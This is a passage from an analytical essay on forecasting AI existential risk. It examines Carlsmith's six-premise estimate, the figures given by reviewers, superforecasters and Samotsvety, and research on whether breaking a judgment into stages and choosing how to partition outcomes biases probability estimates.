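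The third danger is why Carlsmith calls the product of his estimates a lower bound. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one that doesn't look attractive. A system that falls short of his definition of APS might also seek power. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases, making the total 6% or 7%. That total still excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as those caused by people misusing AI.

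Reluctance to give extreme answers probably had little effect on his total. The earlier formula for answers that lean towards 1/2 gives a rough check, if we assume he moved all his answers the same fraction of the way there. He gave the last premise 95%, so that fraction can't be more than a tenth, or his original probability would have been above 100%. Undoing a shift of one tenth changes 65% to 67%, 80% to 83%, 40% to 39% and 95% to 100%, which raises the product only from 5.1% to 5.6%. The change is small because most of his answers were moderate, and lowering the two of the six that were below 50% partly offsets raising the others.

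In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises:

- APS systems become possible and affordable (65%).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%).
- The dangerous ones disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe (20%).

The second probability is 35% instead of 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives. The product is 4.6%, which he again rounds to 5%. Strictly, the shorter version should have the higher probability, because it also includes catastrophes that happen without strong incentives. But his figures are rounded, and 23% for the last premise would have made the product 5.2%.

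He also reverses the argument to list the ways of avoiding catastrophe. In the three-premise version, there is a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible. If they do, there is a 65% chance that safe ones aren't much harder to build. If they are harder to build, there is still an 80% chance that no catastrophe follows. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.95, or 95%

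The reversed list had to agree with the first version, because each probability is 100% minus its counterpart. Carlsmith says he tried to keep his numbers consistent and had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He found the cross-check somewhat helpful but doubted that it did much to remove bias. Giving the reversed list to people who had never seen the original would be a better test.

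He thought it might also be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises, to reveal conditions hidden inside the existing ones. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes a danger in this. Someone could add ten conditions that are practically certain but, out of modesty, give each only 99%. Together these would lower Carlsmith's estimate by about a tenth, from 5.1% to 4.6%. At 95% each, they would lower it to 3.1%.

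Carlsmith's uncertainty was much larger than the difference between his two versions. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. If all six premises had the same probability, it would have to be 61% to give his estimate, 32% to give 0.1%, and 86% to give 40%. His best guess also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. Someone whose answer varies that much could easily give different figures for the stages and the whole even if the layout had no effect.

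### The reviewers' figures

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the draft and estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) published comments from ten named and two anonymous reviewers, including some he added later, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In the next table, the numbered columns show each reviewer's probabilities for the six premises, the product column shows those probabilities multiplied together, and the last column shows the overall probability the reviewer stated.

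| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
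| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |

Three reviewers did not give probabilities for all six premises. The philosopher David Wallace left out the last one, and his probabilities for the other five multiply to 1.7%, close to the 2% he stated overall. An anonymous computer scientist left out the third and gave an overall probability below 0.001%. Soares answered the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix.

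Using six premises doesn't force people to a low answer, since Lifland's probabilities multiply to 30% and Kokotajlo's to 44%. Carlsmith had expected people who disagreed strongly with his conclusion to disagree about the premises too, rather than accept his figures and object only to the method. The table mostly supports this expectation. Lifland's total is almost six times Carlsmith's, and much of the difference comes from the third and fifth premises, each of which Lifland considers about twice as likely as Carlsmith does.

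Modest disagreements about individual premises can also produce a large disagreement about the total. Garfinkel gives every premise at least a third of the probability Carlsmith gives it, yet his total is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's. If both had given only a total, readers might have thought they disagreed completely about some major point.

Kokotajlo is the only one of the nine whose overall figure differs much from the product of his premises. With the first premise at 77%, the other five would have to average about 97% to produce his overall figure of 65%, but his answers for them averaged about 89%. Carlsmith's summary of Kokotajlo's objections includes worries about the multiple-stage fallacy, so Kokotajlo may have thought that his own answers for the premises were too low.

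The summary also includes an argument for giving some weight to more pessimistic people, which could have raised his total without changing his view of any stage. The column for overall estimates covers doom by 2070, and its figures need not come from the premises. Some of the extra 21 percentage points could therefore represent catastrophes that happen without one of the premises being true, which would make his two figures consistent.

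In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives the shorter version's premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thinks this is a bit too low, partly because he estimated quickly without fully allowing for the multiple-stage fallacy, and partly because some catastrophes don't quite fit the premises. He doesn't say how much each reason contributed.

### Why agreement proves so little

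The other eight reviewers' totals closely match their stage estimates, probably because many of them calculated the total by multiplying those estimates. Thorstad almost certainly did, because his overall figure is one in five million, and he is unlikely to have reached that by intuition and then found that it matched his six other answers. When a reviewer multiplied, a match shows only that they did the arithmetic, and biased answers would match just as well.

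Even a reviewer who did think about the total separately would have been influenced by the premises. The instructions in Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*, required reviewers to read the report before answering, so they had already followed a long argument about one particular chain of events. Lifland worried, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that this framing might bias Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards low estimates. If he is right, a reviewer's direct estimate could agree with the product of their premise probabilities because the framing had lowered both.

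The reviewers were also not a random sample, and they didn't always mean the same thing by a premise. Carlsmith admits his wording is imprecise. "Strong incentives" in the second premise, for example, could mean a billion dollars of spending a year or far more. One reviewer could give that premise 50% and another 90% because they had different amounts in mind.

### Twenty-one superforecasters

A larger project followed in 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, to review the report and make forecasts. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), 21 superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment classed ten as experts on AI and eleven as non-experts.

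The individual answers are more useful than the averages, because the product of each person's probabilities for the premises can be compared with the same person's overall figure. Four of the 21 people's answers don't allow a clear comparison. One person skipped a premise, one gave the overall figure only as "less than 1%", and one gave it as "20% or around 0%". The fourth made two sets of forecasts, using different definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them.

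Of the remaining 17, 13 stated a total close to their product. As with Thorstad, some totals are too small to have come from intuition. One superforecaster gave 0.000002%, or one in 50 million, and that person's six answers multiply to 0.00000175%. The other four were:

| Superforecaster | Product of the six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
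| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The first two gaps are factors of about 700 and 37. But expert 4 gave the whole catastrophe the same probability they had already given the fifth premise, 5%, and expert 9 did the same with 15%. They may have repeated a probability that assumed the first four premises were true, or they may have been thinking of a broader event, such as any catastrophe caused by AI. The matches could be a coincidence, but these possibilities make the two experts' answers weak evidence that multiplying stages made their estimates too low.

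Apart from those two, one person stated a total nearly twice the product of their stage estimates, and another stated a total a quarter below theirs. The medians for all 17 people also barely differ, at 0.23% for the product and 0.3% for the stated total. One would expect this if most of them simply multiplied their stage estimates.

### The question Good Judgment asked about bias

Good Judgment's survey included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. It asked forecasters whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. It specified that both estimates covered only catastrophes in which all six premises were true. Without that restriction, a forecaster could have given a higher direct estimate just by including other routes to catastrophe.

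Neither Carlsmith's summary nor the public spreadsheet includes a count of the answers to this question. Four of the 21 forecasters declined to publish their reviews, including expert 4, who had by far the largest gap.

Even a full count would be limited evidence, because forecasters were asked what they would have said before estimating the stages only after they had done so. A forecaster who has just multiplied six answers and got 0.4% may find it hard to ignore that number, and may honestly report that 0.4% feels about right. This anchoring would hide the difference the question was meant to find. To avoid it, Good Judgment could have asked for the direct estimate first, or asked some forecasters only for that estimate.

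### Why the medians don't multiply

After working alone, the superforecasters discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others added forecasts. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 superforecasters, September 2022 | Larger group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
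| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the final column, the estimate made in stages is 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% given for the whole. In September 2022 the difference went the other way, and the product of the medians was about three times the stated total. As with the surveys of extinction risk, we can infer little about how individuals reason from either comparison of medians.

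The example below shows how this can go wrong in both directions. In each group, three forecasters each estimate the probabilities of two stages and multiply them correctly.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Third forecaster | Product of the median stages | Median of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% × 10% = 9% | 10% × 90% = 9% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 25% | 9% |
| Group B | 10% × 10% = 1% | 90% × 50% = 45% | 50% × 90% = 45% | 25% | 45% |

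Everyone in both groups gives consistent answers. The median for each stage is 50% in both groups, so multiplying the medians gives 25% both times. In group A, people who think one stage likely tend to think the other unlikely, so the typical total is much lower than 25%. In group B, most people give fairly high answers to both stages, so the typical total is much higher.

The same thing happened with the real forecasts. In September 2022, 20 of the 21 superforecasters gave probabilities for all six premises. Multiplying each person's six probabilities and taking the median of the results gives about 0.14%, less than a sixth of the 0.9% that comes from multiplying the median probabilities for each premise.

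For May 2023, the spreadsheet contains only the medians, so this check isn't possible. Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, while the stated total more than tripled. The medians fit several explanations. New people had joined, and some may have updated their answers for the premises but not the total. Others may have rounded a very small total up to 1%, or decided that the product was too low, as Yudkowsky would expect.

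The medians are still useful for finding where people disagree. The superforecasters' medians from May 2023 multiply to 42% for the first three premises, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's estimates, but to only 0.5% for the last three, compared with his 25%. So the disagreement was mainly about what would happen after someone built dangerous systems. Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a question of ethics, since it concerns how bad a permanent AI takeover would be. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of all six from 0.2% to 0.5%.

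### A 6% answer to a different question

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI exists by 2070. It then asked how likely it was that, by 2200, humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential because it had lost control of AGI. The median answer in May 2023 was 6%. This is 30 times the 0.2% product, but the two figures describe different events, so the difference does not show that splitting the catastrophe into stages lowers the estimate by that much.

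The 6% estimate is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, while the 0.2% and 1% estimates include the chance that the necessary AI never arrives. The 6% estimate also covers 130 more years and doesn't require strong incentives, a trillion dollars of earlier damage, or any other particular premise.

The assumption about AGI alone could explain much of the difference. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070. If every catastrophe in their 1% happens in a world with AGI by then, the risk in that world is 1% divided by 40%, or 2.5%. The remaining 3.5 percentage points could easily come from the extra years and the additional routes.

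The same group gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice the chance it gave AGI. The two terms are defined differently, but Carlsmith questions whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters also gave a higher chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they more than quadrupled their estimate, from a median of 0.38% to above 1.5%.

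These answers allow another rough comparison between a whole and its parts. The superforecasters also gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060. If that means the same thing as AGI, the chance of both early AGI and extinction is at least 50% × 1.5%, or about 0.8%. Splitting the event therefore gives twice their direct estimate for extinction by any route involving AI, even though the calculation leaves out extinction in worlds where AGI comes later. But the definitions of advanced AI may not match, and the figures are medians, so the gap could arise even if every individual was consistent.

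### Samotsvety's direct estimates

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in online tournaments, also studied Carlsmith's report. Most members had read it, although some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation. They discussed it section by section in weekly meetings, then answered a survey in 2022.

| Question | All 11 forecasters | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Will misaligned AI take over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first? | 25% | 3% to 91.5% |
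| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070? | 38% | 4% to 98% |

To combine its forecasters' answers, Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest, converted the rest to odds and took their geometric mean. For both questions, the forecasters estimated the probability of the whole event, and Samotsvety published no figures for Carlsmith's six premises. Its forecasts therefore don't show what the same people would have answered in stages.

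Samotsvety's 25% and Good Judgment's 0.2% come from different people and cover different events and deadlines, so the gap between them is not good evidence that direct estimates are far higher. When each group directly estimated the risk assuming AGI by 2070, Samotsvety's answer was 38% and Good Judgment's was 6%. These two groups of skilled forecasters therefore differed sixfold even without multiplying stages. Some of that difference may come from the wording, because Samotsvety's question had no deadline of 2200 and included catastrophes other than loss of control.

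The results also depended on which forecasters were included. Samotsvety calculated separate results for the five forecasters who, before joining, had not been highly involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Their results were 14% for the takeover question and 23% for the catastrophe question, well below those for the whole group.

### What a proper experiment would need

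An experiment could separate the effect of the layout from differences between people by assigning forecasters to layouts at random. One group would estimate only the probability of the whole catastrophe. The other would estimate the probability of each of the six premises, and the researchers would multiply these without showing anyone the result. Both groups would need the same background reading, which would not mention six premises or any published estimate.

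Both groups would also have to judge the same event. For a chain like Carlsmith's, the direct question should be how likely it is that all six premises are true by 2070. A separate question could cover catastrophes in which at least one premise is false. Otherwise, a higher direct estimate might reflect either bias in the staged estimate or routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out.

Extra groups could test particular explanations. Some people could judge three premises instead of six, or the same premises reworded as ways to escape catastrophe. Others could judge the fourth premise alone, with no mention of the first three. If their answers were close to those of people told to assume the first three, that would suggest people don't adjust enough for a shared cause. However, everyone judging the fourth premise alone would need to understand "alone" in the same way, since a dangerous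 system can do no damage in a world where nobody can build it.

The experiment would have to be large because people disagree so much. Among the superforecasters of September 2022, the 19 products above zero had a standard deviation of about 1.8 powers of ten. With that much variation, the experiment would need roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between layouts at the 5% significance level. It would need about 110 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fivefold difference.

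Asking the same people both ways, a few weeks apart and in random order, would require far fewer participants. If the gap between a person's two answers had a standard deviation of one power of ten, about 90 people could be enough to detect a twofold effect. Some would remember their first answers and try to be consistent, but comparing people who estimated the stages first to people who estimated the whole first would show how much the order mattered.

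Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this on AI catastrophe by October 2026.

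## Does breaking a judgment into parts make it more accurate?

Breaking a judgment into parts makes it more accurate when people know the parts better than the whole and their errors on the parts are mostly unrelated. Researchers have tested this with quantities that anyone can look up, such as the number of car accidents in a year. Estimating the parts separately greatly improved some very poor guesses but made a few others worse.

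In most of these experiments, participants estimated quantities instead of probabilities. The most encouraging result for probabilities comes from a method that averages conditional estimates, whereas a conjunctive model of AI catastrophe multiplies them. Random errors tend to cancel in an average but build up in a product, so success with one method is weak evidence for the other.

### Rolls of film and postcards

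*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) tested 151 students at the Wharton School on up to five questions with known answers. About half the students in each class answered directly, while the others estimated only the parts. For example, when the question was how much Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, the second group estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the packs used per owner, and the share of the film that was colour.

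The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller. If the true answer is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have an error factor of 5. The table gives the median error factor for each group of students who answered a question.

| Question | Direct estimates | Decomposed estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
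| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 21, 10, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 103, 18, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a contest | 831, 351 | 148, 185 |

Decomposition did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It also prevented many of the largest errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. The gains were generally largest on the questions students found hardest.

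The postcard question is the closest of the five to an unprecedented event. A Philadelphia radio station promised a free rock concert to the school that sent in the most handwritten cards advertising a chewing gum, and the station received 66.5 million cards. Decomposition improved the estimates, but they were still wrong by a factor of more than 100. One part was the average number of cards per participant, and students had no experience that would help them guess it.

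Two of the researchers and another professor chose the parts without knowing the answers. In an extra test, 11 students who made up their own parts did worse on both questions than 11 who used the professors' parts, although chance could explain the difference. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people can learn to build useful calculations for checking an estimate, but false beliefs about the facts in the calculation could seriously bias the result.

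### Questions where splitting backfired

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that decomposition helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers. They reanalysed a 1988 experiment that included six questions of this kind. On those six, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and less disagreement, direct estimates were slightly better, typically wrong by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for decomposed estimates.

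They then recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and tested them on ten new questions. The error factors in this table are geometric means.

| Question | Correct answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
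| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat produced worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

The difference was statistically clear for only five questions. Decomposition improved the answers about the coin, the area of the US, car accidents and wheat, but made the answers about Argentine immigrants worse.

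MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement for the six large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The error factor they give for the decomposed estimates of car accidents also looks too low. They also report that a quarter of the decomposed answers were below about 1.2 million and a quarter were above about 63 million, which implies an average error factor of at least 2.5. Decomposition was still clearly more accurate on that question, because three quarters of the direct answers were below about 1.5 million.

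The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can make a problem harder. One of the parts was the US population, which people typically misjudged by a factor of about two. To get from roughly 250 million people down to the correct answer of 2,800, the remaining parts have to multiply to about 1 in 90,000. People who answered directly didn't have to work with such a small fraction. At least three quarters of the decomposed answers were too high, and a quarter were above half a million.

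Decomposition also made people a little less overconfident. Those who estimated the parts expected 33% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 9% did, compared with 39% expected and 11% actual for those who answered directly. So the method mostly prevented very large errors and did not produce more answers that were nearly right.

People may still feel that the parts are easier to estimate. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked participants for five points on a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single best guess. Some participants did this for the parts, and according to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. That is encouraging, but parts that feel easy can still lead to a wrong answer, and the people who overestimated Argentine immigration might also have found the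 US population easy to estimate.

### Why errors cancel in an average

Suppose an analyst wants the probability that a parliament will ratify a treaty, which depends on whether the government wins the next election. She estimates the probability p that the government wins, the probability a of ratification if it wins, and the probability b if it loses. Then

P(ratification) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

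*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) compared this method with direct estimates in two experiments, with graduate business students answering 32 general knowledge questions. The combined estimates were more consistent than the direct ones when students retook the questionnaire. They were also more accurate under a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises the squared distance between a probability and what turns out to be true. The paper's explanation is that combining the answers reduced random error and made the probabilities less extreme.

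*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* provides a theory of the random error. It treats each answer as a measurement that contains some noise, and derives the noise in the combined estimate from the noise in the parts. Ordinary statistics is enough to show the main idea. If the analyst's three answers have independent random errors with the same standard deviation e, the standard deviation of the combined error is approximately

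e × √(p² + (1 − p)² + (a − b)²)

The first two terms under the square root add up to less than 1, because an estimate that is too high in one case may offset one that is too low in the other. The last term comes from misjudging the election, which matters more when the result makes a bigger difference to the treaty. In this table, p is 50%, and e is 10 percentage points for both the direct estimate and each part.

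| Chance of ratification if the government wins or loses | Errors in those two answers | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | Independent | 7.3 points |
| 70% or 30% | Independent | 8.1 points |
| 90% or 10% | Independent | 10.7 points |
| 70% or 30% | Identical | 10.8 points |

Splitting is more accurate than the direct estimate in the first two rows. In the third, the treaty depends so heavily on the election that the error in p outweighs the benefit of averaging. In the last row, the analyst misjudges the treaty's popularity by the same amount in both cases, so averaging doesn't cancel any of that error, and the uncertainty about the election only adds to it.

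### Why errors build up in a product

Errors can compound when factors are multiplied. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

For a longer chain, suppose that a catastrophe requires six stages, each with a true probability of 40% given the earlier ones, so its probability is 0.41%. A forecaster's answer for each stage is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, which means she might say 60% or 27%. If f is the typical error factor for one stage, n is the number of stages and r is the correlation between the errors, then

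typical error factor for the product = f^√(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here "typical" means one standard deviation, measured on a scale of ratios.

| Correlation between the errors | Typical error factor for the product | Typical range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 0.15% to 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.10% to 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.06% to 2.6% |
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.04% to 4.7% |

Some errors cancel even in a product. If none did, the total would always be wrong by a factor of 11.4, as it is in the last row. But in every row, the total is less accurate than any single stage. Multiplying can still be worthwhile, because a direct estimate might be less accurate than the product. If the forecaster's direct estimate were typically wrong by a factor of 5, she would do better to multiply in the first two rows and to estimate directly in the last two.

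The errors in a model of AI risk are probably correlated, since one mistaken belief about AI's power can affect the estimate at every stage. The tendency to give probabilities too close to 1/2 is a different problem. Because it is consistent, asking the same forecaster again and averaging her answers would not remove it.

The business students' results therefore don't support multiplying. Part of their improvement came from less extreme probabilities, and an average always falls between the estimates that go into it. A product of probabilities is at least as low as the smallest of them, so a long chain tends to give more extreme answers. Evidence on compound events, which require several things to happen, is also less encouraging. When untrained forecasters judged such events, combining their separate and conditional probabilities gave forecasts no better calibrated than their direct ones.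 (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.)

### How many parts should there be?

Analysts have often chosen by intuition how many parts to break a judgment into. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, point out that both this choice and the way the analyst recombines the parts can significantly affect the estimate.

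Averaging judgments of separate scenarios can reduce error, but the benefit depends on how hard each scenario is to judge. Suppose a forecaster considers four equally likely scenarios and judges each one as accurately as she would judge the whole. If her errors are independent, the error in her average would typically be half as large as if she had judged the whole directly. With sixteen scenarios, it would be a quarter as large. But a narrow scenario is often harder to judge than a broad one. If her error for each of the four scenarios were twice her error for the whole, the benefit would disappear.

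*Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticises earlier analyses for assuming that accuracy stays the same as the number of scenarios grows, which it calls unreasonable and, for some of the quantities involved, mathematically impossible. For instance, an error of 10 percentage points is plausible for a scenario with a 50% probability, but twenty equally likely scenarios have a probability of 5% each, and the same error would be twice that. The paper models how accuracy might change and finds that splitting may always help, never help, or help only when the number of scenarios is close to optimal. In the last case, asking directly is more accurate than splitting too finely.

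Ratings of how desirable something is are less sensitive to the number of parts. *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992) compared overall ratings with ratings built by adding up scores for separate features. The added-up ratings had less random error, and the number of features made no significant difference. But this result applies to sums, and preferences have no correct answer to check them against.

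In a product, each new stage brings its own error, so an extra stage helps only if it makes the others easier to judge. Suppose the forecaster with six stages splits each into two. If her errors are independent and she still misjudges every stage by a factor of 1.5, the typical error in her overall estimate grows from a factor of 2.7 to 4.1. To keep it at 2.7, she would have to judge each of the twelve stages to within a factor of about 1.33.

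### Do good forecasters succeed because they split questions?

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Barbara Mellers, later advised aspiring superforecasters to break hard problems into manageable ones. One participant recalled that the best forecasters do this constantly, which could be a reason to credit the method for their accuracy.

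The strongest evidence in Kokotajlo's (2019) review, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, is a randomised experiment in which some volunteers received about an hour of training and others none. The trained group was more accurate in all four years. But the training covered base rates, common biases, averaging different forecasts, statistical models and the rules of probability, so the experiment can't show how much any one technique contributed.

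When trained forecasters explained a forecast, the project also asked them which of its principles they had used. Only one principle, comparing the question with similar past cases, had a significant positive correlation with success. That correlation could have another explanation, because forecasters may find it easier to think of past cases for questions that are easier to answer.

Forecasters who split questions into parts might be more accurate for other reasons. The best forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge and spent longer on their forecasts, and people like that might also split questions more often. A fair test would have each forecaster split some questions, chosen at random, and answer the others directly. No study of human forecasters from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

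The tournament questions were also very different from questions about extinction. Most concerned events less than a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A direct answer can be too high by at most a factor of 2.5 if the true probability is 40%, but by a factor of thousands if it is 1 in 10,000.

### Rare events with many stages

That difference could favour decomposition for AI catastrophe. Decomposition helped most when direct guesses were very poor, and direct estimates of extinction seem unstable, since the median among FRI's college graduates fell by a factor of 600,000 when the format and examples changed. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to struggle with very small numbers, such as an American's chance of dying from botulism in the next year (about 1 in 100 million), as well as very large ones. But all the extreme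 quantities they tested were large.

Botulism is also an easier case than AI. An analyst can divide recorded deaths by the population, and both numbers are easier to find than the probability is to guess. In a chain like Carlsmith's, there is partial evidence about some early stages, such as how much companies are investing in AI. Later stages, such as whether an AI system that has caused great damage would go on to disempower humanity, are more like the number of postcards per participant. Splitting the question doesn't give a forecaster knowledge about a stage that nobody has observed.

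The formulas in the quantity experiments were also correct by definition or nearly so. If the students had known the true population, family size and rates of camera ownership and film use, their calculation would have given the right amount of film. But Carlsmith's six premises give only a lower bound on the probability of AI catastrophe, even if the probability given for each premise is right.

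Researchers can ask the same people again a few months later to measure whether splitting a judgment into parts makes AI forecasts more consistent. This doesn't show whether the forecasts are more accurate. Someone who always answers 50% for each of six stages will get an overall probability of 1.6% every time, whatever the true risk is.

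## How can a risk analyst detect and reduce these effects?

The simplest way to detect these effects is to ask about the same event in two layouts and compare the answers. To reduce them, an analyst can choose the branches more carefully, ask experts to explain their inconsistencies, or adjust the answers with a formula. Every remedy has a drawback, usually that it requires more questions or more experts. Researchers have mostly tested the remedies on subjects other than AI, and a correction can make two answers agree without making either accurate.

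### Choosing the branches

The choice of branches can affect answers even when nobody has forgotten a possibility. Fox and Clemen asked MBA students how likely various business schools were to come first in the next *Business Week* ranking. One group divided 100% among Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, Wharton and "none of the above". Another group divided it between Wharton and a single category that named the other four schools and mentioned any others. The median for Wharton was 30% with six categories and 60% with two, although both groups had read the same names.

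The linear formula for the pull towards equal shares suggests how to choose branches. It implies that the error on each branch is

w × (1/n − belief)

which is zero when a branch deserves exactly an equal share. An analyst can therefore reduce the error by splitting large branches and merging small ones until they have roughly similar probabilities. Take the earlier forecaster who gave loss of control 60%, misuse 30% and other causes 10%. With w at 0.3, her answers on three branches were 52%, 31% and 17%. If the analyst splits loss of control into two equally likely parts, her totals become 57%, 28.5% and 14.5%. The figure for misuse is now slightly further from her belief, but the three errors add up to 9 percentage points instead of 16.

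To do this, the analyst needs a rough idea of the answers before asking the questions. A pilot survey could provide one, but branches that one expert considers equally likely may seem very unequal to another. The method also can't help with a yes/no question about a rare event, where the equal share is always 50%.

The purpose of the estimate can narrow the choice of partition. *How many alternatives* points out that people often face contestable or incomplete partitions, and considers how a decision-maker's preferences might determine which one to use. For example, if a government would respond to two kinds of misuse in the same way, the analyst has little reason to separate them.

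No partition is neutral, so a careful analyst uses at least two. Suppose the analyst gives the same forecaster one tree that splits misuse into four and another that splits loss of control into four. Comparing the forecaster's answers would show that the layout alone could change her probability of loss of control by 15 percentage points.

Telling people about the other partition may not be enough. In one experimental market, students traded on basketball and football results for eight weeks, and the organisers told each group which categories the others were trading. The students still paid more in total for a range of results when it was split into two.

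### Giving experts different trees

An analyst can measure a layout's effect by randomly assigning experts to different trees, as in the experiment proposed earlier for Carlsmith's premises. The analyst should calculate each expert's total before averaging across the group, rather than multiply the group's medians for each stage.

This method is reliable with hundreds of people, but most panels of AI specialists are far smaller. If 20 experts were split evenly between two trees and disagreed as widely as the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, chance alone could make the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40.

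A small panel does better if every expert answers both versions, a few weeks apart and in random order. If the gap between an expert's two answers has a standard deviation of one power of ten, the average gap among 20 experts would rarely exceed about threefold by chance.

Experts sometimes draw their own trees, and an analyst then has to combine probabilities for categories that don't match. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* is about this problem.

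### A direct estimate before the stages

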